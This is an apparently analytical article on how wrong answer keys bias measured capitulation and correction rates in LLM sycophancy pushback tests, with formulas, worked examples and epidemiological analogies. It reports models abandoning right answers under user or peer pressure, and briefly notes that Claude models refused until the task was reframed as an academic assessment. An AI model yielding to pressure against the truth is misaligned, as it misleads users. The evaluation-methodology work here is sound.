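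These rates depend on the answer key, so its errors distort them too. Some answers marked wrong are right and some marked right are wrong, which mixes the two groups, so the true gaps are probably somewhat wider. The answer format may also affect the rates. Kim and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stay there. A "maybe" that the key marks wrong is easy to hold under pressure, because a user who expresses doubt hardly contradicts it. The same models might behave quite differently in a test with four distinct diagnoses.

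### Which answer the user argues for

D also depends on the test. Suppose a model has given the answer on a wrong key. If the user argues for the true answer, the model has a good chance of recognising it. If the user argues for another wrong answer, the model may have no better reason to move than it had before. Let q be the share of these cases in which the user names the true answer. Then

D = q × D(true named) + (1 − q) × D(wrong named)

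where each D on the right is the share of wrong answers that the model leaves in that situation.

The careful model's 80 percent could arise in this way. Suppose it leaves a wrong answer 95 percent of the time when the user names the true one, and 20 percent of the time when the user names a different wrong one. If the user names the true answer on 16 of the 20 questions, the model makes 15.2 + 0.8 = 16 changes, as in the table above. Other ways of choosing the user's answer give the same model a different score, even if its rate on right answers stays at 2 percent:

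| How the tester chooses the user's answer | Questions (of 20) on which the user is right | Wrong answers the model leaves | Measured rate C\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most plausible alternative to the key | 16 (assumed) | 16 | 3.7% |
| A random option other than the key | about 7 | 9 | 2.9% |
| An answer that an expert has confirmed is false | 0 | 4 | 2.4% |

With a random choice, the careful model scores 2.9 percent and the obstinate model 3.0 percent. The ranking is right again, even though the answer key has not changed.

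The figure of about 7 comes from the four-option format. When an answer is marked right, the tester pushes one of the three options other than the keyed one. If the key is wrong, one of those three is normally the true answer, so a tester choosing at random pushes it a third of the time.

In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) use two of these methods in one test, MedQA-Followup. Their direct suggestions name a randomly selected option other than the key, for example by saying that a senior clinician believes it is correct. For their misleading contexts, GPT-4.1 receives the question and the keyed answer, picks the most plausible of the other options, and writes a passage in its favour. This produces a persuasive case for a wrong answer, provided the key is right. If the key is wrong, the most plausible remaining option will often be the correct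 one. Because GPT-4.1 is also told to include factual medical information, the "misleading" passage can then be a sound argument for the right answer, and a model that accepts it loses a point.

Another approach is to test every alternative. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) take the MedQA questions that a model answered correctly according to the key, ask each one again with each of the three other options as the suggestion, and average the results. This removes the chance variation from suggesting one option at random, but when the key is wrong, one of the three suggestions is still correct. On their ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, it is one in nine, so a wrong key distorts the average less.

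Christophe and colleagues also subtract an allowance for instability, which they estimate from cases where the model moves to an option that nobody suggested. A wrong key can distort this allowance too. If the user suggests a wrong answer and the model moves to the true answer instead, the calculation counts this correction as random noise.

When the answer key is wrong, a test that introduces the options one at a time will almost certainly present the model with the true answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stick-or-switch" test in which a model first chooses between the keyed answer and one alternative. If it picks the keyed answer, the user suggests the remaining alternatives in turn until the model switches or the options run out. To earn full marks on a wrongly keyed question, the model has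 to reject the true answer at some point.

Wrong keys can affect another part of the same test even more. Guo and colleagues remove the keyed answer, add "none of the above", and check whether the model sticks with that as the user suggests the other options. If the key is wrong, this removes a wrong option and leaves the true answer in place. "None of the above" is then incorrect, and a model that chooses the true answer fails. This can happen on any wrongly keyed question, including those where the model would never have agreed with the key, so a low r doesn't prevent it. Wrong keys still can't account for the main result. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 kept to "none of the above" 21 percentage points less often when it saw the options one at a time than when it saw them all together, and a key error rate of 2.9 percent could produce less than 3 of those points.

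At the other extreme, an expert can check that the user's claim is false, as a physician did for Ping and colleagues. The physician rejected one claim, that red meat is a dietary source of iron, because it is true. This check does not remove wrong keys, so π stays about the same. But it brings q close to zero, so the user will rarely talk a model out of a wrong answer by giving it the right one.

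### What naming an answer does to C and D

Sometimes the user says only that the model is wrong, without naming an answer, so any improvement has to come from the model reconsidering its answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured how much difference naming an answer makes. They were auditing SycEval, which reported that objections raised before the model answers cause more capitulation than those raised afterwards. They noticed that SycEval's two weakest rebuttals name an answer when they come beforehand but not when they come afterwards, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effect of content.

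The missing version adds "I think the answer is X" to SycEval's bare objection and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that ended on the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. The increase was largest for Llama-3.1-8B on SycEval's own free-text questions, at 49.5 points for the weakest rebuttal and 47.5 for the next. It fell to a few points at the two stronger levels, where SycEval's wording already names an answer. When the early and late objections both named an answer, the early one produced less capitulation in three of the five comparisons.

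Gupta and colleagues report separately how naming an option affects right and wrong first answers to multiple-choice questions, which is useful for studying wrong keys. The user named a wrong option when the first answer was right and the right option when it was wrong.

| | Gives up a right answer, none named | Gives up a right answer, wrong one named | Moves from wrong to right, none named | Moves from wrong to right, right one named |
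|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 43.5% | 12.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 59.2% | 44.2% | 96.0% |

The columns on right answers correspond to C. The columns on wrong answers give only a minimum for D, because D also counts moves from one wrong answer to another. When the user names the right answer, D exceeds C by at least 34 to 41 points, depending on the model. With π at 2.2 percent, as in the invented test, that would add roughly 0.8 to 0.9 points to C\*, or more if the models also moved between wrong answers. When the user names no answer, the minimum gap is smaller, at 12 points for Qwen3-4B and 15 for Llama. For Qwen2.5-3B, D could be higher or lower than C, since the model gave up 18.5 percent of its right answers and corrected only 12.1 percent of its wrong ones.

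Qwen3-4B comes closest to the careful model in the example. It hardly ever gave up a right answer for a wrong one the user named, but it accepted a right one in about two cases out of five. This selectivity sets it apart from the other models, but would count against it on a test with wrong keys. Llama accepted nearly everything, so its high D doesn't indicate good judgement. The bias formula doesn't distinguish between these two patterns because it uses only the difference between D and C.

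All three are small open models, and the multiple-choice questions cover general knowledge and science, so the exact figures will not apply to a current medical system. But the experiment shows that a small change of wording can shift C and D by different amounts. Gupta and colleagues found another example when they moved SycEval's request for a concise answer from the pushback into the original question. Llama's rate of giving up right answers fell from 54.7 to 42.8 percent in the free-text test, while its rate of correcting wrong ones barely changed. Two testers using the same questions, faulty key and model could therefore get different amounts of bias if they word their prompts differently.

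### How much of a published result wrong keys could explain

We can bound the distortion without knowing D. Even if a model gave up every wrong answer that matched a wrong key, those changes would add no more than π to C\*. They can't exceed εr as a share of all the questions in the test, and so can't exceed ε. These bounds are enough to sort some published results into those that wrong keys might explain and those that they can't.

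In MedQA-Followup, Manczak and colleagues used all 1,273 MedQA test questions and reported accuracy against the answer key before and after the pushback. They tried five wordings of a wrong suggestion and five neutral requests to think again that named no answer.

| Accuracy against the key | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 92.5% | 91.2% |
| After a neutral request to think again (average of five) | 92.0% | 84.6% |
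| **After a wrong suggestion (average of five)** | **89.5%** | **48.6%** |
| Least harmful wrong suggestion | 93.0% | 69.0% |
| Most harmful wrong suggestion | 85.4% | 31.7% |

Wrong suggestions lowered GPT-4.1's score by an average of 3.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 42.6. If 2.9 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, changes on those questions can account for at most 2.9 points of either drop. That is nearly all of GPT-4.1's drop but only a small part of Claude's, so errors in the key cannot explain Claude's large drop under this kind of pressure.

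For GPT-4.1, wrong keys probably account for much less than the limit. To reach it, the model would have to match every wrong key at first and then abandon all those answers. If it instead matched two thirds of them and changed its answer only when the randomly chosen option was the true one, wrong keys would account for 2.9 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.6 points, a fifth of the fall. The most harmful wording, which told the model what an answer checker expected, lowered GPT-4.1's score by 7.1 points. At least 4 of those must come from questions with a correct key. So GPT-4.1 probably does give way sometimes, although the average alone would not prove it.

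The fall in accuracy is also a net figure. It combines answers that moved away from the key with answers that moved towards it:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × G\* − p × C\*

Here G\* is the measured correction rate. If GPT-4.1 moved to the key on none of its marked-wrong answers, its 3.0-point fall means that it left 3.2 percent of its marked-right answers. If it moved to the key on 20 of its roughly 95 marked-wrong answers, it gained 1.6 points and must have lost 4.6 points on marked-right answers. C\* would then be about 5 percent, and wrong keys could explain a smaller share of it.

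Some answers first marked wrong must have changed to the keyed answer, because GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 percent, above its starting accuracy, after one of the wrong suggestions, that several colleagues had chosen another option. The suggestion never names the keyed answer, so the model can only have reached it by reconsidering the question. Sometimes the random option will have been the wrong answer the model had already given, so the "pushback" supported that answer. The accuracy figures don't show any of this, and accuracy could stay the same even if dozens of answers changed in each direction.

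The misleading contexts did much more harm. When the user said they had found the passage in a search, GPT-4.1 fell to 47.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.5 percent. These passages are the most likely to argue for the true answer when the key is wrong, but wrong keys can still account for at most 2.9 points of falls that were 45 and 78 points. How the tester chooses the user's answer can decide a close ranking, but it can't make a few dozen wrong keys produce falls that large.

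In a later summary of the same project, Manczak and colleagues describe a set of 1,050 "quality-filtered" questions and report results for more than 15 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 93.9 to 25.5 percent when it received a misleading passage. The filter removed 223 questions, or 17.5 percent of the original test. That could have removed most of the wrong keys, but the summary does not explain how the filter worked. If experts rechecked the answers, both ε and π should have fallen. If the filter instead dropped questions on which strong models disagreed with the key, it would have removed the wrong keys that models reject and kept the ones they accept. In that case ε would fall but π would hardly change, because only accepted wrong keys contribute to π.

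Errors in the answer key matter most when the measured capitulation rate is very low, like GPT-OSS-120B's 0.41 percent in the test by Ping and colleagues. If half a percent of the model's answers marked right were actually wrong, and it left four fifths of those, that alone would produce a rate of 0.4 percent, so its true rate could be practically zero. The same error would hardly affect the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's 14.12 percent. The check on the user's claims makes it unlikely that a model would leave such a high share of its wrong answers, but a model could still leave a wrong answer after rethinking it.

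That test also shows how a tester can raise r by accident. In half of the trials, Ping and colleagues put the reference answer into the model's instructions and described it as verified, to imitate a system that looks up medical information. The share of first answers marked right rose from 83.4 to 96.6 percent. When the reference answer is wrong, the instructions give the model the wrong answer, so r approaches 100 percent. They also give the model a reason to keep that answer, which should lower D. The bias could therefore go up or down, but the model would start from the wrong answer on nearly every wrongly keyed question, and the tester would score it as robust for keeping it.

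## First answers marked wrong: when losing a right answer counts as correction

In many pushback tests, the scripted user also challenges answers that the tester marked wrong and argues for the keyed answer. SycEval's progressive changes come from these challenges. When the key is wrong, the user may be trying to talk the model out of a right answer.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeats SycEval's design on MedQuAD, pushing back with evidence that a language model invents to support the reference answer. If the reference answer is false, this evidence pushes the model under test toward a false answer, and the tester records giving in as an improvement. The test also keeps only the first 600 characters of each reference answer, so the judge could mark a correct reply wrong because the text supporting it was cut off.

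### The formula for the measured correction rate

Of the first answers marked wrong, a share π′ are truly right and the rest, 1 − π′, are truly wrong. The model gives up a share C of the right answers and a share D of the wrong ones. If it moves to the keyed answer every time, the measured correction rate is

G\* = π′C + (1 − π′)D

Subtracting D gives the bias:

G\* − D = −π′(D − C)

The correction rate is too low for a model that gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones, because some of the answers it keeps are right but marked wrong, and too high for a model that gives up right answers more readily.

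The formula works best when the user names the keyed answer, because most changes are then to that answer, and it works badly when the user only objects. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) put trivia questions to two small models and challenged their answers without naming another. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42 and 43 percent of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5 and 14 percent of the time. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that these rates are not symmetric, because a model can drop a right answer for many wrong ones, but only one answer counts as a recovery. In a test like theirs, C and D in the formula for G\* would have to be the rates of moving specifically to the keyed answer.

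To find π′, start with the wrong keys that the model does not match. They make up a share ε(1 − r) of all items, and the tester marks every first answer on them wrong. The tester marks 1 − p of all items wrong, so

π′ ≤ ε(1 − r) / (1 − p)

The two sides are equal if the model gives the true answer whenever its answer differs from the wrong key. Otherwise, some of the answers that differ from the key are also wrong, and π′ is smaller.

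### Why π′ grows as models improve

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but the wrong keys stay in the test, so they account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong. The table uses the MedQA estimate of 2.9 percent for ε. For r it uses two thirds, the rough figure for Med-Gemini, and 0.3, for a model that matches fewer wrong keys.

| Measured accuracy, p | π′ at most (r = 0.3) | π′ at most (r = 2/3) | π (r = 0.3) | π (r = 2/3) |
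|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 92.5% | 27% | 13% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 41% | 19% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 68% | 32% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4.1 scored 92.5 percent on its first answers in MedQA-Followup, and at that score up to 27 percent of the answers marked wrong could be right. A model that scored 97 percent would have only 38 of MedQA's 1,273 questions marked wrong, and up to 26 of those answers could be right. π changes little across the table because the tester marks most answers right at every level.

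A model that knew every true answer would score 97.1 percent, because its answers would differ from the key wherever the key is wrong. Every answer marked wrong would be right, so the model could only be credited with a "correction" for giving up a right answer.

### The 80 marked-wrong questions in the example

In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the tester marks 80 first answers wrong. The key is wrong on 40 questions, and the model matched it on 20 of them. If the model gave the true answer on the other 20, then π′, the share of first answers marked wrong that are actually right, is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. The remaining 60 are ordinary mistakes on questions where the key is right.

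The careful model and the obstinate model have the same rates as before. A third, compliant model gives up 90 percent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The user argues for the keyed answer on all 80 questions. Some of the counts below are averages, so they are not whole numbers.

| | Careful model | Obstinate model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 60 | 48 | 3 | 54 |
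| Right answers lost, out of 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Changes the tester counts as corrections | 48.4 | 3.6 | 72 |
| **Measured rate G\*, out of 80** | **60.5%** | **4.5%** | **90%** |
| **True rate D** | **80%** | **5%** | **90%** |

The test puts the careful model's correction rate at about 60 percent, when the true rate is 80, because the model keeps nearly all of the 20 right answers that were marked wrong. The compliant model's measured rate is accurate because it gives up right and wrong answers equally often, but in 18 of the 72 changes counted as corrections, it gave up a right answer. The test shows it leading the careful model by about 30 points, when the real lead is 10.

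(The careful model's 80 percent is a simplification. The previous section supposed that it leaves a wrong answer 95 percent of the time when the user names the true one, as the user does on these 60 questions. It would then correct 57 of them, and its measured rate would be 72 percent.)

Some real models are about as compliant. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four small open models general questions, showed them the answers of six simulated peers, and asked again. When all six gave the keyed answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched to it on 98.2 percent of the questions it had first answered wrong. When all six gave the same wrong answer, it dropped 95.5 percent of its right answers. The correction rate alone would make this model look excellent. If the key were wrong, the keyed answer all six peers gave would be false, and the model would probably adopt it.

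Under the break-even rule in *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), pushback raises accuracy when first-answer accuracy is below G\*/(G\* + C\*), where G\* and C\* are the measured correction and capitulation rates. The careful model's threshold is about 94 percent and its accuracy is 92 percent, so pushback helps a little. It produces 48.4 apparent corrections and 34 apparent capitulations, a net gain of about 14 questions. The true gain could be as high as 46 if every wrong answer the model abandons becomes a right one. Most of the difference comes from 16 abandoned answers that were wrong but had been marked right, which the tester subtracts but in that case should add.

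Lee also found that allowing longer replies raised the correction rate much more than the capitulation rate. With replies limited to 96 tokens (roughly, word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers to MMLU questions and gave up 8.4 percent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent and gave up 13.6 percent. If we take these rates as D and C, a π′ of 25 percent would lower the measured correction rate by 1 point under the short limit and by 7 points under the long one. Letting the model finish its reasoning makes the test fairer, but it also makes the result more sensitive to errors in the answer key.

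### How wrong keys shrink the contrast between right and wrong answers

A good model should be more willing to leave a wrong answer than a right one. The contrast D − C measures this, and a tester can estimate it by comparing the two halves of the test:

G\* − C\* = [π′C + (1 − π′)D] − [(1 − π)C + πD]

Collecting the terms in C and D gives

G\* − C\* = (1 − π − π′)(D − C)

So wrong keys multiply the true contrast by 1 − π − π′. In the example this is 1 − 0.022 − 0.25, or about 0.73. The careful model's true contrast of 78 points is measured as 57, and the obstinate model's 2 points as 1.5.

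When some members of two groups are placed in the wrong one, each group's average moves towards the other's, so the gap between them narrows. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this statistical result to a 1973 paper by Aigner. Epidemiologists have a similar rule for studies that misclassify who was exposed to a hazard. If such errors are equally common among people with and without the disease, they usually make an effect look smaller, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

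The measured contrast has the wrong sign only if π + π′ is greater than 1, which means right answers are more common among those marked wrong than among those marked right. The sum stays below 1 even for the virology questions in MMLU. With a third of the keys wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 60 percent, it is at most about 0.83 if r is zero, and 0.70 if r is 45 percent. The measured contrast would therefore have the right sign, but could be as little as 17 to 30 percent of the true contrast.

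The sum could exceed 1 even for a nearly perfect model. If the model's only mistakes are answers that match a wrong key, every answer marked wrong is actually right. π′ is then 1, and any such mistake raises the sum above 1. The comparison would also rest on very few answers marked wrong.

### What happens when yielding depends on more than truth

There is good evidence against the shrinkage formula's assumption that a model's chance of giving way depends only on whether its first answer is truly right. Under this assumption, the careful model, for example, gives up 2 percent of its right answers whether the tester marked them right or wrong.

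Models give in more often when they are unsure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a new wrong option. On a set of difficult diagnostic questions, the models switched an average of 29.0 percent of the time when certain and 39.6 percent when uncertain. On treatment questions, the rates were 24.5 and 35.1 percent. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.4, at 1.4 points for diagnosis and 6.5 for treatment. Huang and Zhang found a much larger gap on moral questions, where a fairly confident opposing opinion moved models about 40 points more when their own answers were split than when they were unanimous.

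Wrong keys are not spread randomly across questions. Audits find many disputed keys among hard questions, where a model may be right but unsure. Suppose the careful model gives up six, or 30 percent, of the 20 right answers that the tester marked wrong. Its measured correction rate rises from 60.5 to 67.5 percent. That is closer to its true correction rate on ordinary mistakes, 80 percent, but only because the model gave up more right answers.

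Copying errors can have the opposite effect. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are easy, and a model may defend a right answer to an easy question more firmly than usual. This could change G\* a lot for a model that usually gives up right answers, but would hardly change it for one that rarely does.

Dropping the assumption means replacing two rates with four. Let C₁ and C₂ be the rates at which the model gives up right answers that the tester marked right and wrong respectively, and let D₁ and D₂ be the same for wrong answers. Then

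C\* = (1 − π)C₁ + πD₁

G\* = π′C₂ + (1 − π′)D₂

The simple formula requires C₁ = C₂ and D₁ = D₂. Even when the questions are equally hard, a test's design can make D₁ and D₂ differ, because the user names the true answer after every ordinary mistake marked wrong but after only some of the wrong answers that match a wrong key.

Farahat shows how much this kind of pattern can matter outside medicine. A language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not, and Farahat compared pay between the two groups. The model missed more than half of the remote jobs, and the missed ones paid about 8 percent more than similar ones it identified. In the group of advertisements where remote work was rarest, the true gap in log pay was 0.42. Mixing the two groups would by itself have reduced the gap to 0.25, but the measured gap was 0.14. Dividing by the shrinkage factor would therefore have recovered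 only part of the true gap.

The halves of a pushback test are also hard to compare, even with a perfect key. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder than those it gets right, so a low correction rate may partly reflect questions the model can't answer even with help. D − C still describes what the model does, but not how well it would tell a right answer from a wrong one on equally hard questions.

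### How PubMedQA's labels were made

The largest published contrast between right and wrong medical answers discussed so far comes from Kim and colleagues' test on PubMedQA, so the dataset's labels matter here. For *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) had two M.D. candidates label the title questions of 1,000 research papers "yes", "no" or "maybe". One read the whole abstract, and the other read it without the conclusion. If they chose the same label, they kept it. Otherwise they discussed the question and dropped it if they still disagreed.

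The final labels are 55.2 percent "yes", 33.8 percent "no" and 11.0 percent "maybe". "Yes" means the paper's own results point that way, not that the answer holds for every patient. For a question about whether a drug helps, "no" means the study found no significant difference. The labellers chose "maybe" when the paper reported that the answer was true under some conditions and false under others, or when the question covered several treatments and only some worked.

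These rules leave room for reasonable disagreement. Suppose a small trial finds no significant benefit from a drug. The label is "no", but a doctor might answer "maybe" because the trial was too small to settle the matter. A model that answers "maybe" for the same reason is marked wrong.

Jin and colleagues estimate that the share of wrong labels "could be as low as 1%". The labeller who saw the conclusion was wrong 9.6 percent of the time, measured against the final labels, and the other labeller was wrong 22 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 2 percent of questions. Jin and colleagues assume that the two labellers would then agree on the same wrong label about half the time, which gives the 1 percent. The estimate leaves out any mistakes that remained after discussion and doesn't account for later evidence, so the answer key's error rate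 could be considerably higher.

### GPT-5 and the Sticky Incorrect Ratio

Kim and colleagues used the PubMedQA labels only to sort first answers into right and wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the ten models tested, wrote the four objections for each question and judged after each round whether the answer had switched between "yes", "no" and "maybe". The objections express doubt about the model's answer and do not argue for the label. A wrong label therefore puts the first answer in the wrong group, but it doesn't change what the user says or how the judge grades the reply.

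A switch counts from the round in which it first happens, even if the model later returns to its original answer. A switch from one wrong answer to another also counts. The figure for answers marked wrong is therefore a change rate and not strictly G\*, but the shrinkage formula applies to it directly.

Kim and colleagues define the Sticky Incorrect Ratio as the share of marked-wrong answers that a model holds through all four rounds, divided by the share of marked-right answers that it holds. A ratio above 1 means that the model holds marked-wrong answers more often. GPT-5 held 31.6 percent of its 291 marked-wrong answers and 11.6 percent of its 709 marked-right answers, a ratio of about 2.7. Among OpenAI's models, the ratio ranged from 1.8 for o4-mini to 5.1 for GPT-4.1. It was between 1.1 and 1.9 for the Gemini models and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

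Some of these ratios depend on only a few answers. GPT-4.1 held just ten of its 400 answers marked right (2.5 percent), so holding a few more would have changed its ratio substantially. The Claude models refused to answer under the original instructions, so Kim and colleagues gave them different ones that presented the task as an academic assessment of abstracts. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception.

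Could wrong labels have created GPT-5's preference for its wrong answers? Suppose, for illustration, that π is 0.02 and π′ is 0.15. Then 14 of the answers marked right are wrong and 44 of those marked wrong are right, which means that at least 6 percent of the labels are wrong. The shrinkage factor is 1 − 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.83, so the measured gap of 20 points corresponds to a true gap of 20 / 0.83, or about 24:

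| GPT-5, answers held through four rounds | As measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| Wrong answers | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Sticky Incorrect Ratio | 2.7 | 3.2 |

If yielding depends only on whether the first answer is truly right, and π and π′ add up to less than 1, then wrong labels make the asymmetry look smaller than it is and cannot have created it.

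The result is less certain without that assumption. In the worst case, GPT-5 kept all 44 right answers marked wrong and dropped all 14 wrong answers marked right. It would then have dropped about 83 percent of its right answers and 82 percent of its wrong ones, and the asymmetry would almost disappear. This is unlikely, but a milder version is plausible if many of the 44 are "maybe" answers to questions whose labels are too definite.

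The OpenAI models' tendency to stay with "maybe" could also produce a high Sticky Incorrect Ratio, even with perfect labels. Only 110 of the 1,000 labels are "maybe", so a model that often gives that answer will usually be wrong. GPT-4.1's first answers scored 40.0 percent, well below the 55.2 percent it would have scored by always saying "yes", which would be consistent with frequent "maybe" answers. Comparing only first answers of "yes" would help to distinguish between the explanations. If GPT-5 also keeps its wrong "yes" answers more often than its right ones, its tendency to stay with "maybe" can't fully explain the high ratio.

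## Correcting the rate when the error rates are known

A tester who knows π and π′ can undo the distortion, because C\* and G\* are mixtures of the same two unknowns:

C\* = (1 − π)C + πD

G\* = π′C + (1 − π′)D

To remove D, multiply the equation for C\* by 1 − π′ and the equation for G\* by π, then subtract. What remains on the right is (1 − π − π′)C, so

C = ((1 − π′)C\* − πG\*) / (1 − π − π′)

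Removing C instead gives the matching formula for D:

D = ((1 − π)G\* − π′C\*) / (1 − π − π′)

For the careful model in the invented test, C\* is 3.70 percent, G\* is 60.5 percent, π is 2.17 percent and π′ is 25 percent:

C = (0.75 × 0.0370 − 0.0217 × 0.605) / 0.728 = 2.0%

The formula for D gives 80 percent. For the obstinate model, with measured rates of 3.0 and 4.5 percent, the formulas return 3 and 5 percent. After the correction, the careful model ranks first.

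### Tests that challenge only answers marked right

Some tests, including the one by Ping and colleagues, never challenge an answer marked wrong, so they have no G\*. The tester is left with one equation and has to assume a value for D:

C = (C\* − πD) / (1 − π)

The careful model changed 34 of its 920 marked-right answers, and 20 of the 920 were wrong. The assumed D determines how many of the 34 changes the tester sets aside:

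| Assumed D | Changes set aside as leaving a wrong answer | Changes left for the 900 right answers | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 24 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 (the actual value) | 16 | 18 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 14 | 1.6% |

The range is 2.2 points wide, which is more than the true rate. Adding questions does not narrow it, because its width, π / (1 − π), depends only on π. For a model that capitulates 40 percent of the time, an uncertainty of about 2 points would hardly matter.

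Assuming the same D for every model leaves the ranking wrong. At D = 0.5, the careful model has a corrected rate of 2.7 percent and the obstinate model 2.0 percent. The order changes only if the tester knows that one model abandons wrong answers much more readily than the other.

### The same correction in disease screening

Epidemiologists have long had this problem with screening tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and worked out the adjustment. It uses the test's *sensitivity*, the share of ill people who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people who test negative:

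share ill = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 people are ill, and the test has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The test is positive for 18 of the ill and 49 of the healthy, or 6.7 percent of everyone. The formula gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2 percent.

In a pushback test, the answer key corresponds to the screening test, and a right first answer corresponds to the illness. The key's sensitivity is the share of truly right answers that the tester marks right, and its specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that the tester marks wrong. In contrast, π is the share of answers marked right that are truly wrong, and π′ is the share of answers marked wrong that are truly right. Epidemiologists call 1 − π the positive predictive value and 1 − π′ the negative predictive value.

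A tester can also correct the rates using sensitivity and specificity, which is the *matrix method* of epidemiology. The careful model gave 920 truly right first answers, of which the tester marked 900 right, so the sensitivity is 97.8 percent. It gave 80 truly wrong ones, of which the tester marked 60 wrong, so the specificity is 75 percent. (These equal the predictive values only because the key made 20 mistakes in each direction.) Let R and W be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the model abandoned in the whole test. The 34 changes after a right mark and the 48.4 after a wrong mark are then

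34 = 0.978R + 0.25W

48.4 = 0.022R + 0.75W

The solution is R = 18.4 and W = 64. Dividing by 920 and 80 gives 2 percent and 80 percent, as before.

In *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi (2013) compared the matrix method with an "inverse matrix" method, which works from predictive values, on data where people's exposure to a hazard had been misclassified. The inverse matrix method gave more precise estimates from the same data in every situation they simulated, but it requires knowing the predictive values for the data at hand.

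*Estimating disease rates from a diagnostic test* (Yanagawa and Gladen, 1984) treats a problem even closer to pushback, in which people take a test twice so that researchers can estimate how many fall ill and how many recover in between. The apparent rates differ substantially from the true ones. A multiple-choice pushback test is easier to correct in one respect, because a wrong key stays the same for both answers, whereas a diagnostic test can make a new error the second time that looks like a change in health.

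### Which error rates carry over to another model

In screening, sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new population better than predictive values do. If the test above is used in a town where 200 of 1,000 people are ill, 180 of the ill people and 40 of the healthy people test positive. The positive predictive value is 82 percent, compared with 27 percent before, although the test has not changed.

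A pushback test's key error rate ε is the same for every model that takes the test, because it describes the questions. π and π′ also depend on which wrong keys the model matches and how many ordinary mistakes it makes. Suppose a newer model takes the invented test. It matches only 4 of the 40 wrong keys, gives the true answer on the other 36, and makes 14 ordinary mistakes.

| | Careful model | Newer model |
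|---|---|---|
| Key error rate, ε | 4% | 4% |
| Agreement with wrong keys, r | 50% | 10% |
| Measured accuracy, p | 92% | 95% |
| Marked-right answers that are wrong, π | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Marked-wrong answers that are right, π′ | 25% | 72% |

If the newer model gives up 1 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, its measured rates are 1.3 and 23.1 percent. A tester who reuses the careful model's π and π′ would calculate a C of 0.7 percent and a D of 31 percent, and would wrongly conclude that the model ignores most valid corrections.

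Switching to sensitivity and specificity does not solve this, because the answer key's specificity varies from model to model, whereas a screening test's specificity does not depend on how many people are ill. A wrong key marks a wrong answer right only if the model happens to give that particular answer. The careful model does so in 20 of its 80 wrong answers, so the specificity is 75 percent. For a weaker model with 200 wrong answers, 20 of them matching a wrong key, the specificity would be 90 percent. A tester with a reliable ε therefore still has to estimate r for each model.

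*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting different models' scores with the same error rates can be badly misleading. The errors in that study came from a model grader, but the algebra is the same. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error because the grader was much worse at telling right from wrong answers when they came from Gemma, and the interval made the wrong result look certain.

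### Error rates from another set of questions

ε only carries over between models that answer the same questions. It varies widely from one subject to another, as the audit of MMLU showed. In the next table the tester analyses the careful model with the correct r of 50 percent but takes ε from elsewhere.

| Assumed ε | π | π′ | Corrected C | Corrected D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 69% |
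| 4% (the actual value) | 2.2% | 25% | 2.0% | 80% |
| 8% | 4.3% | 50% | −1.7% | 123% |

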